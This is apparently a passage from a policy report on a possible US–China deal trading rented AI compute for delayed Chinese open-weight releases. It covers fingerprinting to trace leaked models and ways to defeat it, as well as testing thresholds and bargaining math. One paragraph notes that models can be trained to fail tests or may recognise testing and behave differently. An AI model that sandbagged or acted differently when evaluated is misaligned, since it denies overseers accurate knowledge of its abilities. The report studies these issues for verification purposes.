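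Washington would therefore depend on people to report violations. Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblower programmes work less well when few people know about a violation and those people are loyal. Hundreds of employees may know that their company is training a large model, but it would take only a handful to send a copy abroad. An engineer in Beijing who reported them to the Americans would take an enormous risk.

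Chips are easier to track than model weights. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how trusted servers can estimate a chip's location from the time it takes to respond. If Washington sold chips to China as part of a deal, it could use this method to check that they were still where the buyer said. The method doesn't work for weights, because they can be copied to many places and a copy stored on a drive doesn't respond to a server.

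Unlike a secret transfer, a leak is visible to everyone, so the dispute would be about its cause. China could break its promise by arranging an anonymous upload and plausibly blaming hackers. In 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. It turned out to be a private model that a company had shared with early users, according to *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025). Fortune reported in April 2026 that outsiders had gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most restricted model, though it did not report that they had obtained the weights.

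A deliberate leak would have little commercial value for Moonshot, which could not put its name on the release, advertise it to investors or collect licence fees from the companies that hosted it. A government that wanted to retaliate against Washington, or to help a partner without admitting it, would have more reason to arrange one. Investigators should therefore be more suspicious of a leak during a political quarrel, although criminals and unhappy employees can act at such times too.

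### Tests before release

A promise to test models before publishing them would be easier to check, provided the developer kept good records. Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties in testing another country's models: making sure the testers have the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and designing tests that work.

Open release makes it easy to check that the testers had the right model. At the start of the tests, the developer could give inspectors a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single weight would change the code. Once the weights were public, anyone could recalculate the code and see whether the company had released the tested version.

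Protecting secrets is harder while the model is still private. Some Nvidia chips have a secure mode that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the weights from the testers. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a determined government. Inspectors could also run the tests at the developer's site, but Chinese companies would probably object to foreigners working so close to their most valuable files.

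Without inspectors, Washington would have the developer's report and could repeat the tests after publication. Repeating them would expose many false reports, and the risk to its reputation might keep a company honest. But repeated tests cannot show that a company acted on bad results before it published, and an honest company may have missed something.

Washington might also struggle to offer the same evidence in return. MacCarthy (2026) pointed out in August, in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, that Washington's voluntary review of new models apparently excludes open-weight ones. A Chinese regulator could also grant or refuse a licence without any American seeing the file. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

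### How investigators trace a model

To catch a disguised release, investigators need to find out where an unfamiliar model came from. Training leaves patterns in a model's weights and behaviour that usually survive later changes. Researchers compare these patterns, called fingerprints, between models.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes a way to test whether a suspect model is a modified copy of another, using only the suspect model's answers. The method selects 40 multiple-choice questions on which the original model consistently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely gives. A modified copy tends to repeat these mistakes. In one example, a fine-tuned version of an Alibaba model chose the original's answer on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model chose it on 10.

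Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma identified 87.8 percent of related pairs when the researchers set it to wrongly flag 1 percent of unrelated pairs. That is good for checking one suspicious file but much less good for screening a whole website. If Hugging Face screened 1,000 uploads, five of which came from withheld Chinese models, Stemma would flag about four of the five, along with about ten unrelated models. Zhang and colleagues warn against using its results as the only basis for an accusation.

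Investigators who can run the suspect model on their own machines can do better. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes TrFP, a method that puts the same 200 texts through two models and measures how strongly each layer changes the numbers passing through it. TrFP identified all 98 related pairs and wrongly linked none of the 672 unrelated ones. The paper also tests five older methods on the same models, with very uneven results.

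| Method | What it compares | Related pairs identified | Unrelated pairs wrongly linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stemma | Answers to chosen questions | 87.8% | 1% |
| TrFP | Changes from layer to layer | 100% | 0% |
| PCS | The weights themselves | 91.7% | 0% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights | 93.9% | 0% |
| REEF | Internal numbers at one layer | 100% | 100% |
| CREF | Internal responses to chosen concepts | 100% | 97.9% |
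| AttnDiff | How models divide their attention between words | 100% | 71.4% |

REEF wrongly flagged every unrelated model because models trained on similar text come to represent it in similar ways, whoever built them. It also measured similarity with a formula that can give two sets of random numbers a score close to 1. An agreement that relied on such a method would lead to false accusations almost every time someone used the method. TrFP's perfect score is encouraging but doesn't prove that it never errs. A method that wrongly linked one unrelated pair in 300 would still have about a 10% chance of making no mistakes on 672 independent pairs.

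Several things can defeat these tests. PCS lost almost all trace of the original after researchers removed parts of a model to make it smaller. Nasery and colleagues studied how a dishonest company hosting a copied model could alter its answers to hide its origin, and they largely or completely defeated ten fingerprinting methods while keeping the model useful. They did not test Stemma, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew where its questions came from could train a model to answer them differently. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that publishing verification methods can help people evade them.

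A company could also distil a private model into a new one, which might inherit many of the original's abilities but none of its weights. These methods would classify the two models as unrelated.

It is also uncertain whether these results hold for much larger models. Zhang and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 200 times as many. The rules for declaring a match are also based on experience with known models. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises most such rules for having no guaranteed error rate, which would matter if a false match could end a deal between governments.

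The largest obstacle for a US–China agreement is access to the original model. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) assumes that the original's owner will usually run the test, to look for thieves. Under a release agreement, that owner would be the Chinese company under suspicion.

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, offer a partial way round this. They add up the squares of the weights in each layer and compare how the totals rise and fall from layer to layer in two models. Models from the same series have similar patterns even when they differ in size. In tests on more than 110 pairs of models, this method distinguished models of the same series from independently built ones more clearly than older methods, one of which did worse than guessing. Investigators could compare an unknown file with a company's earlier public models. A match would suggest who built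 it, but there might be no match if the developer had changed its design between generations.

### How thresholds can mislead

Arms inspectors have sometimes relied on a physical measurement. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by the neutrons they gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nobody has a comparable measurement for the harm an AI system could do. Governments would have to use substitutes, such as the training compute, size and rank used in the Chinese draft.

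Training compute is hard to check even for inspectors who have the weights. Qwen3.8-Max would be well below China's draft limit if trained on 100 trillion tokens and just over it if trained on 180 trillion. The weight files would have the same size and layout either way, so inspectors would need the developer's records or a way to monitor its data centres. Companies can also spread one training run across several sites, which makes the total compute harder to add up.

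Scher and Thiergart write that the size of a training run is only "sometimes" a proxy for risk. Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a compute limit that covers dangerous models today may miss them in two years. It may also miss gains like those GLM-5.3 made in hacking during the last stage of training, which usually uses much less compute than the main run.

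Anyone can count a published model's parameters, although automatic counters make mistakes with compressed files. But the count is a poor measure of danger. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion parameters, far below China's draft limit of 2 trillion, so the limit would not have covered it. Yet before releasing the model in August 2025, OpenAI found that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

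An overall ranking could also have missed it. On Epoch AI's general scale, gpt-oss-120b appeared to be several months behind the leading models on the day it came out. A deal would do better to set separate limits for biology and hacking, as DeepSeek's policy does. Testers would still disagree in close cases. Estimates of GLM-5.3's lag in hacking ranged from four to seven months, so a rule requiring a six-month lag could have allowed or forbidden its release depending on whose estimate was used.

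A model can also score below its real ability. The testers may give it poor tools or instructions, or the developer may have trained it to fail the questions that testers were expected to ask. Some models may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. The result also depends on the choice of test. After Moonshot cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training, a simple quiz about hacking techniques might have made the model look much safer than the British network tests did.

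Testers can reduce this problem by fine-tuning the model before they test it, as an attacker might, and by keeping their questions secret and changing them often. But Baker and colleagues note that proving a model scores below an agreed limit doesn't prove that the limit prevents the harm governments care about. A limit also gives developers a reason to score just below it.

### An anonymous upload

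The Hugging Face page *numbat* shows how a suspicious leak might begin. Its anonymous author, burner22, described 7.72 terabytes of files as an unfinished Anthropic model and invited others to copy them. As evidence, burner22 cited a codename from leaked Anthropic software and the fact that all the files fitted together. Neither proves much, because anyone could have read the codename and a forger could fill files of the right shape with random numbers. The page still showed 5,846 downloads in a month.

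If China agreed to keep Qwen4-Max private and an anonymous account then uploaded what looked like its weights to Hugging Face, someone with a one-gigabit connection could copy the files in less than three hours. Copies would probably exist in several countries before Hugging Face's staff had read the first complaint.

The next day, a university with enough chips loads the files and finds that they work. Its researchers can use Stemma in reverse to check whether the model is really Qwen4-Max. The method needs full access to one model, which the uploaded weights provide, and only text answers from the other. The researchers can therefore find the uploaded model's unusual mistakes and then put the same questions to Alibaba's hosted Qwen4-Max. In tests of models running under different instructions and settings, Stemma caught 93.5 percent of related pairs at the same 1 percent rate of false accusations.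 But Alibaba could alter the hosted model or take it offline as soon as it heard about the upload.

Later that week, another group compares the upload with Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights are public. Chen and colleagues' method should show a weaker match if the upload is a separately trained member of the same family than if it is a modified copy. A modified copy of Qwen3.8-Max would break no promise, since anyone could have made it. But if Alibaba built Qwen4-Max by training Qwen3.8-Max further, a leaked Qwen4-Max would look much like a copy modified by someone outside the company.

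Alibaba could help settle this by letting inspectors run TrFP on the original. A TrFP fingerprint takes less than 0.3 megabytes, so the company would not have to hand over the weights. It might still refuse, citing trade secrets. It would be better for inspectors to take the fingerprint when the deal began, before anyone had a reason to argue about it. They would still need to check that Alibaba had shown them the right model, and to keep their test texts secret.

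By now the investigators may be confident that the file is Qwen4-Max, but they still don't know who uploaded it. Alibaba says a hacker stole it. The logs that could prove this are on Alibaba's servers, and the Chinese government, which controls them, has its own interest in the answer. American intelligence agencies might know more but be unwilling to reveal how they know it. The two governments could avoid arguing about intent by agreeing in advance to treat any appearance of a withheld model as a breach, but China might then lose chips because of a real theft.

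### Getting a warning before release

The investigation makes no difference to an attacker who wants the model, because the weights were available the day they were released. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* concludes that everything a developer does before release matters more because the release is irreversible. For the same reason, government checks should come early enough to stop a release.

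Chinese developers often launch a model up to two weeks before they publish its weights. Testers can evaluate the model in that time, and Washington could complain to Beijing before the weights were out. China's registration system could give Beijing earlier notice, which it could pass on to Washington. But a company that wanted to break the rules could launch a model and publish its weights on the same day.

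Download sites could also screen releases. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that authorised auditors test every model for risks such as hacking and biological weapons, and that sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub host foreign open models only after they pass. This could stop a careless release from spreading through the most popular sites, but a Chinese site such as ModelScope could still host the files, and people could still send them to each other directly. Nvidia, the new owner of Hugging Face, would also profit from any chip sales that the deal allowed.

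Better monitoring might not keep a deal safe for long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause frontier AI. In the model, cooperation can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. As computing power grows, a country that cheats can reach the frontier faster, so the other has less time to respond.

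Release restraint would have a similar weakness, even though it would let both countries keep developing models. Chinese companies would train stronger private models while the best public ones improved more slowly. After two years of restraint, a single leak could give attackers two years of progress at once. The extra chips China received under the deal would make that jump larger.

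## What terms could such a deal have, and would either side keep them?

Under the deal most likely to last, China would delay releasing its strongest models by some months in return for rented computing power, which Washington would license for short periods. If one side stopped, the other could soon stop too. The trade would benefit both governments only under fairly narrow conditions. It would fail if China values open release highly, or if developers elsewhere publish equally capable models. American politics is a further obstacle, because Anthropic, which would gain from fewer Chinese releases, opposes selling AI chips to China.

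### Four designs

A deal could limit releases through a fixed delay, a shared ceiling or matching tests. Staged licences could be offered in return for any of these limits.

| Design | What China would do | What the United States would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | Publish its strongest weights six months after the hosted launch | Provide compute | Attackers eventually get every model |
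| Shared ceiling | Publish nothing above an agreed level of ability in hacking or biology | Provide compute and hold its own developers to the same level | Both sides must accept the same tests |
| Matching tests | Test strong models by agreed methods before release | Provide a little compute and test its own models the same way | A government can ignore a bad result |
| Staged licences | Keep to one of the limits above | License compute for a few months at a time | Companies can't plan around short licences |

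A fixed delay between a model's hosted launch and the release of its weights needs the least agreement, because the two sides only have to compare dates and don't have to measure the model's abilities. A developer might start the delay early by opening an unfinished model to a handful of customers, so the terms would have to define what counts as a launch and require the developer to release the weights of that same version.

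A six-month delay would cost Moonshot some income. Kimi K3 went on sale on 16 July 2026, so its weights would come out on 16 January 2027, almost three months after Moonshot began selling the next model. Cloud companies would presumably pay less to host a model that Moonshot had already replaced. Moonshot would keep its subscribers, though, and China could still say that its companies publish their models.

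China would give up even less by agreeing to matching tests. Charlie Andrade, a student at the University of Kansas, describes one version in China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). Before releasing a frontier model, developers in both countries would test whether it crosses any of three red lines: improving itself without human approval, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, and carrying out cyberattacks on its own. The US testing centre CAISI and a Chinese counterpart would define the terms together.

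Andrade thinks this could work where tariffs failed. About two dozen organisations build frontier models, whereas Washington tried to restrict trade by some 50,000 exporters, many of whom rerouted their goods through third countries. He argues that no company can avoid a measurement standard this way. But a developer can avoid it by training a model to score badly on the test. Andrade also doesn't say who would stop the release of a model that didn't meet the standard.

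Washington would have trouble matching a compulsory Chinese test. Trump's executive order of June 2026 lets developers give the government early access to a model for up to 30 days, but it rules out using those arrangements to create mandatory licences.

A shared ceiling would protect defenders longest, because a model above it would stay private as long as the ceiling remained in force. The two governments have used the same number in their export rules. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the US Commerce Department published in January 2025 and never enforced, covered closed weights trained with more than 10^26 operations, and China's October draft uses 10^26 as one of its limits. But the American rule didn't control open weights and the Chinese draft promises them automatic licences, so a joint ceiling would require both governments to restrict the kind of release they have so far treated most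 leniently.

### The July proposal to cap American open models

On 13 July 2026 the Washington Post reported, citing a single anonymous source, that the US government and AI companies were exploring a release framework for American open models that could use the abilities of the leading Chinese open models as a reference point. A second-hand summary added that an American model no stronger than those Chinese models might get a quicker path to release.

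Other accounts soon turned this into a rule that American models must not surpass Chinese ones. *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor* (2026), an unsigned commentary, explains why the evidence doesn't support that version. Nobody has produced a draft or an agency document, the White House has not confirmed the idea, and it is unclear whether officials would compare models by hacking, programming or overall ability. A quicker path for weaker models is also a much milder policy than a ban on stronger ones.

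On 14 July a senior official signalled that the White House might still act on China-related concerns about open models, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). Semafor also reported that companies such as Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, had pitched their own framework to the administration.

Three weeks later, on 4 August, officials showed AI companies the finished framework for voluntary reviews. It exempted open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the text also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. The framework therefore contained no cap. However, officials told the companies that they were considering adding open models later,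 according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), and Xinhua cited people familiar with the plan as saying that a leap in ability could bring an exempt model under review.

The reasoning behind a reference line matters for a deal even if the idea was never adopted. If anyone can already download an equally capable Chinese model, stopping an American company from publishing one prevents little harm and loses the company customers. The same is true for Beijing if American developers publish models as strong as the ones it holds back. Each country's limit is therefore worth more when the other has one too, which is a good argument for a shared ceiling.

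However, the level of the best Chinese open model would make a bad ceiling. If the ceiling applied only to American developers, it would rise whenever a Chinese company published something stronger, so Moonshot could decide how capable a model its American competitors were allowed to publish. If it applied to both countries, it would never rise, because no developer in either could publish anything better than the best open model on the day the deal began. The governments would have to choose a level of ability themselves and agree on when to raise it.

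The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from October 2026, proposes encouraging open releases in the United States instead. American laboratories would publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests, and would get antitrust protection so that they could cooperate against theft and distillation. If Congress adopted this alongside a deal with China, Washington would be rewarding Chinese companies for holding models back and American ones for publishing theirs. The two policies could coexist only if both countries used similar risk tests.

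### A simple model of the bargain

China should accept a deal if the extra compute is worth more to it than open release of the affected models. The United States should accept if the expected gain in security is worth more than what it loses by letting China have the extra compute. Washington has to discount that gain three times, because China might have withheld the models anyway, it might break its promise, and another developer might publish something equivalent even if China keeps it.

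For a deal that pays in rented chips, the two conditions are:

China: n × v > L

United States: S × a × h × u > n × c

All the values below are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of extra chips Chinese companies may rent | Open to negotiation |
| v | Yearly value to China of each chip, beyond the rent | $20,000 |
| L | China's yearly loss from replacing open release with hosted access | $2 billion |
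| S | Yearly US security gain if the deal fully worked | $10 billion |
| a | Chance that the restraint is additional | 50% |
| h | Chance that the restraint holds | 80% |
| u | Chance that no other developer undoes it | 75% |
| c | Yearly cost to US security of each chip | $15,000 |

Only the value of a chip is even loosely based on market prices. The price of an H200 on China's unofficial market rose by roughly $73,000 in a year, which is about $18,000 for each year of use if a chip lasts four years. Nobody has measured what the United States would gain from a year without the strongest Chinese releases, and reasonable people could put it ten times higher or lower.

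With these values, China needs at least 100,000 chips to make up for its $2 billion loss. The three discounts cut the United States' expected security gain by 70 percent, from $10 billion to $3 billion, which justifies up to 200,000 chips. Any number in between leaves both sides better off. At 150,000 chips, China has a net gain of $1 billion a year and the United States $750 million.

A package of 150,000 chips would be less than a quarter of the lowest estimate of what Chinese companies were renting abroad before the November rule, so Washington could offer it by licensing part of the access it has just restricted. Beijing would value only the chips that its companies couldn't have rented without a deal, and would give little in return if it expected Washington to approve the licences anyway. Washington should likewise offer little for an end to releases that China would have stopped on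 its own.

The model probably overstates how many chips China would need, because a startup with more chips loses less by keeping its weights private. It also treats China as a single decision-maker, although Moonshot would bear more of the loss than Alibaba.

### When the room for agreement disappears

The table below varies two values, China's loss and the chance that no other developer undoes the restraint, and holds the rest fixed. Each cell gives the number of chips that would satisfy both sides.

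| Chance that nobody undoes it | China loses $1 billion | China loses $2 billion | China loses $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50,000–200,000 | 100,000–200,000 | 150,000–200,000 |
| 60% | 50,000–160,000 | 100,000–160,000 | 150,000–160,000 |
| 45% | 50,000–120,000 | 100,000–120,000 | No deal |
| 30% | 50,000–80,000 | No deal | No deal |

If restraint would lose China $2 billion, the two sides have no room for agreement when the chance that nobody undoes the restraint is below 37.5 percent. American policy could push the chance below that level. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants Washington to make safer American open models a national priority. Chinese restraint would achieve little if those models were as capable as the Chinese ones and criminals could still strip out their safeguards. If the safeguards survived modification, American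 models could replace the Chinese ones for ordinary users without helping attackers as much.

How much China would lose depends mainly on how many models the limit covers. Andrade borrows three conditions for economic pressure to work from William Norris, a scholar at Texas A&M University. The target must need the trade more than the other side does, must be unable to buy the same thing elsewhere, and must face a demand small enough to be worth granting. A limit on a few flagship models could meet the last condition, but a demand that China abandon open models would not, because Beijing has made them part of its industrial policy.

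Chips only partly meet the condition about alternatives, since Chinese companies can turn to Huawei, weaker legal chips and smugglers. As these alternatives improve, each American chip is worth less to China. If the value of a rented chip fell from $20,000 to $10,000, China would need 200,000 chips to cover a $2 billion loss. In the original example, the United States could justify at most that many, so neither side would gain from signing.

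### What each side could gain by breaking its word

A series of small exchanges is much safer than one large one. China can't withdraw published weights and the United States can't recover shipped chips, but Washington can refuse the next chip export licence and Beijing can stop or allow the next release.

If Washington shipped 150,000 H200s at the start and they lasted four years, they would be worth $12 billion to China at the illustrative rate. Four years of restraint would cost China $8 billion. Once the chips had arrived, China would do best financially by publishing its models at once, since it would keep the $12 billion and avoid the $8 billion. A government that cares about its reputation might still honour the deal, but Washington would have nothing left to withhold if China broke it.

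With rented chips and quarterly licences, China would lose more by breaking its promise than it would gain. Each quarter it would receive compute worth $750 million and give up $500 million by withholding models, for a net gain of $250 million. If it published a withheld model just after a renewal, it would save $500 million that quarter. Washington would then stop renewing the licences, and China would lose its net gain in each of the remaining 15 quarters, a total of $3.75 billion.

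This works only if China expects the deal to continue. With two quarters left, China would gain as much as it lost by breaking its promise, and in the last quarter it would lose nothing. A deal with a fixed end date is therefore weakest near the end. The two governments could reduce this problem by renewing the deal regularly without setting a final date.

The United States could break the deal just as easily. It could accept three months of restraint and then refuse to renew the licences. It suddenly stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025. Under quarterly licences, China would lose the value of one quarter's restraint and could then publish the models. A company that had trained its staff and built its service around the rented chips could lose far more, and a startup may not begin a long training run on computers it might lose in weeks.

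One compromise would be a one-year licence that Washington extends by three months each quarter, so that companies always have nine to twelve months of guaranteed access. But after a breach, Chinese firms would keep that access until the licence ran out. A longer guarantee would therefore make the deal more useful to companies but weaken the penalty.

Small payments don't limit the harm from a single release, which depends on how far the new model exceeds the best one already available, and so on how long China has been holding models back. Under a ceiling fixed for two years, developers would accumulate two years of unpublished progress, and if the deal collapsed, they could publish all of it in a week. Under a six-month delay, the backlog would never grow much beyond six months. If such a delay had begun in June 2026, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro would all still have been private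 at the start of December.

Any ceiling should therefore rise on a published schedule, so that older models are released as defenders prepare for them. This would give up some protection against biological weapons, because defences against them take longest to develop. The governments could keep a fixed limit on biological capabilities alone, since few businesses would miss them.

Staging also helps with leaks whose cause nobody can establish. Washington could respond to a suspicious upload by skipping one quarterly extension while keeping the rest of the deal in force. China would lose some compute even if hackers had stolen the file, but that risk would give it a reason to guard its models better.

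### Would payment invite more threats?

Alibaba has kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private for its own reasons. If Washington offered compute for each flagship that stayed private, Alibaba could announce a plan to publish the weights, then receive compute for cancelling it. Beijing could likewise relax its export rules before a negotiation so that it could offer to tighten them, much as Washington used its controls on chip-design software in 2025.

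A Chinese threat to publish another model like GLM-5.3 would be credible, because China has already allowed one such release, but a threat to publish a model that could disable Chinese banks would be hard to believe. The United States would therefore be most likely to make concessions in response to an empty threat when the model poses an intermediate risk, which is also where a deal could add the most restraint.

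Washington could reduce the problem by paying for each quarter of restraint by a listed group of companies, rather than for each model withheld. Announcing an extra model would then earn nothing until the next renewal. Washington could also base the price on what those companies published before talks began, which would mean paying more for restraint by Moonshot than by Alibaba.

Beijing might still demand more at each renewal as its models improved. Washington would need to be willing to let the deal lapse, and it has other measures available. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List in 2025, which would have cut off American access to them without a licence. They also considered making American companies that host Chinese models guarantee the models' security. *Washington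 Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 Washington had put no Chinese open-model developer on the list over distillation.

These measures are an imperfect response to a threat, because a company with no American income left would have less to lose by publishing its next model.

### A smaller lead and a new president

In May 2026 the Commerce Department placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Axios. Two months later, the British estimate put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months. The estimates used different tests, so they don't prove that the gap shrank by that much, but a deal should work even if the gap is smaller.

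With a five-month gap, a six-month delay gives defenders eleven months. If the gap shrank to two months, the same delay would give them eight, and Washington would need a nine-month delay to get back to eleven. If the deal instead counted the waiting period from the release of the first comparable American model, the delay would adjust automatically, but the two governments would have to agree on which models were comparable.

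If the gap were smaller, Washington would also demand more for compute, because officials who think an extra 100,000 chips might put China ahead will want far more for them than officials who feel secure. In the worked example, doubling the cost to Washington of each chip to $30,000 lowers the most it would give to 100,000 chips, which is the fewest China would accept. But each new Chinese release would also be more dangerous, so Washington might gain more security from the deal. Which effect is larger depends on whether Washington fears criminals or the Chinese government more.

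American companies may be able to widen the gap themselves. Zhou describes measures Anthropic introduced in October to make distillation harder, including one that stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning. If the measures work and Chinese models fall further behind, a delay would matter less and Washington could wait.

American policy often changes with the president. Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report large training runs, and the government later revoked the whole order. The Commerce Department abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule before enforcing it. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his successor could cancel a deal that rested only on licences. If Beijing expected that, it would have good reason to keep its promise through most of 2027 and 2028 but very little in the last few months of Trump's term.

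Even without competitive elections, Beijing can also change its position quickly, as its reported cut in H200 imports showed. A deal that gave China rented compute instead of chips would at least not depend on Beijing's import approvals.

### Who in the United States would object

Nearly 200 American startups have warned Trump that banning Chinese open models would destroy hundreds of startups and leave the market to Anthropic, according to *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026). A deal would harm them less than a ban, because they could keep the models they already use. With a six-month delay, they would still get later models. With a ceiling, they might never get the best ones and would have to buy access from a competitor.

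The companies most worried about open models might not support the deal. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both companies have warned officials about powerful open weights. Anthropic, however, considers chips for China the greater danger. Nvidia wants to sell more chips, but it signed the July letter in favour of open models. No large American company obviously supports both halves of the deal.

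MacCarthy and Schonander note that members of Congress who want stricter export controls are trying to limit which Chinese companies can use American technology in data centres abroad. Such limits would rule out the most practical concession the United States could offer. The administration can grant licences without a vote in Congress, but a law could forbid them, and the threat of such a law would make Chinese companies doubt that their access would last.

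Some Democrats would probably object to how the administration made the deal. In August, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand called its approach to AI "unfocused" and "ad hoc" in a letter reported by Fortune (2026), and Senate Democrats argued that unclear rules had driven American companies to cheaper Chinese models. They could easily attack a private understanding about licences, renewed every three months, in the same terms. Publishing the conditions would help in Congress but make it harder for Beijing to present its restraint as a domestic safety policy.

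### Restraint without payment

The alternative is parallel restraint, which MacCarthy and Schonander favour. Neither government's limits would depend on the other's. Washington would give up no compute and Chinese companies would have no reason to invent releases, but Beijing would still publish models that worry only Washington.

The worked example allows a rough comparison of the two approaches. A trade for 150,000 chips brings the United States $3 billion in expected security and costs it $2.25 billion, a net gain of $750 million. Parallel restraint would match that gain if it produced a quarter as much security as the trade. If the trade required 100,000 chips instead, parallel restraint would need to produce half as much. Washington should therefore prefer the trade only if it would secure much more restraint than Beijing would adopt after an exchange of test results.

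That exchange could change what each side wants. Beijing might not know how easily attackers could use one of its models against Chinese hospitals, and a convincing American test could change its decision about releasing the model. Washington could also limit its own open models above a dangerous level of capability. Beijing could then hold back similar models without losing their users to American developers. Neither step requires the two governments to agree on what chips are worth.

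Parallel restraint can also fail without either side breaking a promise. If Beijing postponed a release for six months and then went ahead with it, Washington would have no licence to withhold in response. This matters less for models that both governments fear, since each has its own reason to keep holding them back. For a model like GLM-5.3, which Beijing chose to publish despite warnings, Washington would probably have to offer something in return for restraint.

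Before the United States offers any concessions, the two governments could compare test results for the next few strong models and see which ones China holds back anyway. Washington would then know more about how much restraint it needed to bargain for. But if Beijing expected an offer later, it might release a few models it would otherwise have kept private.
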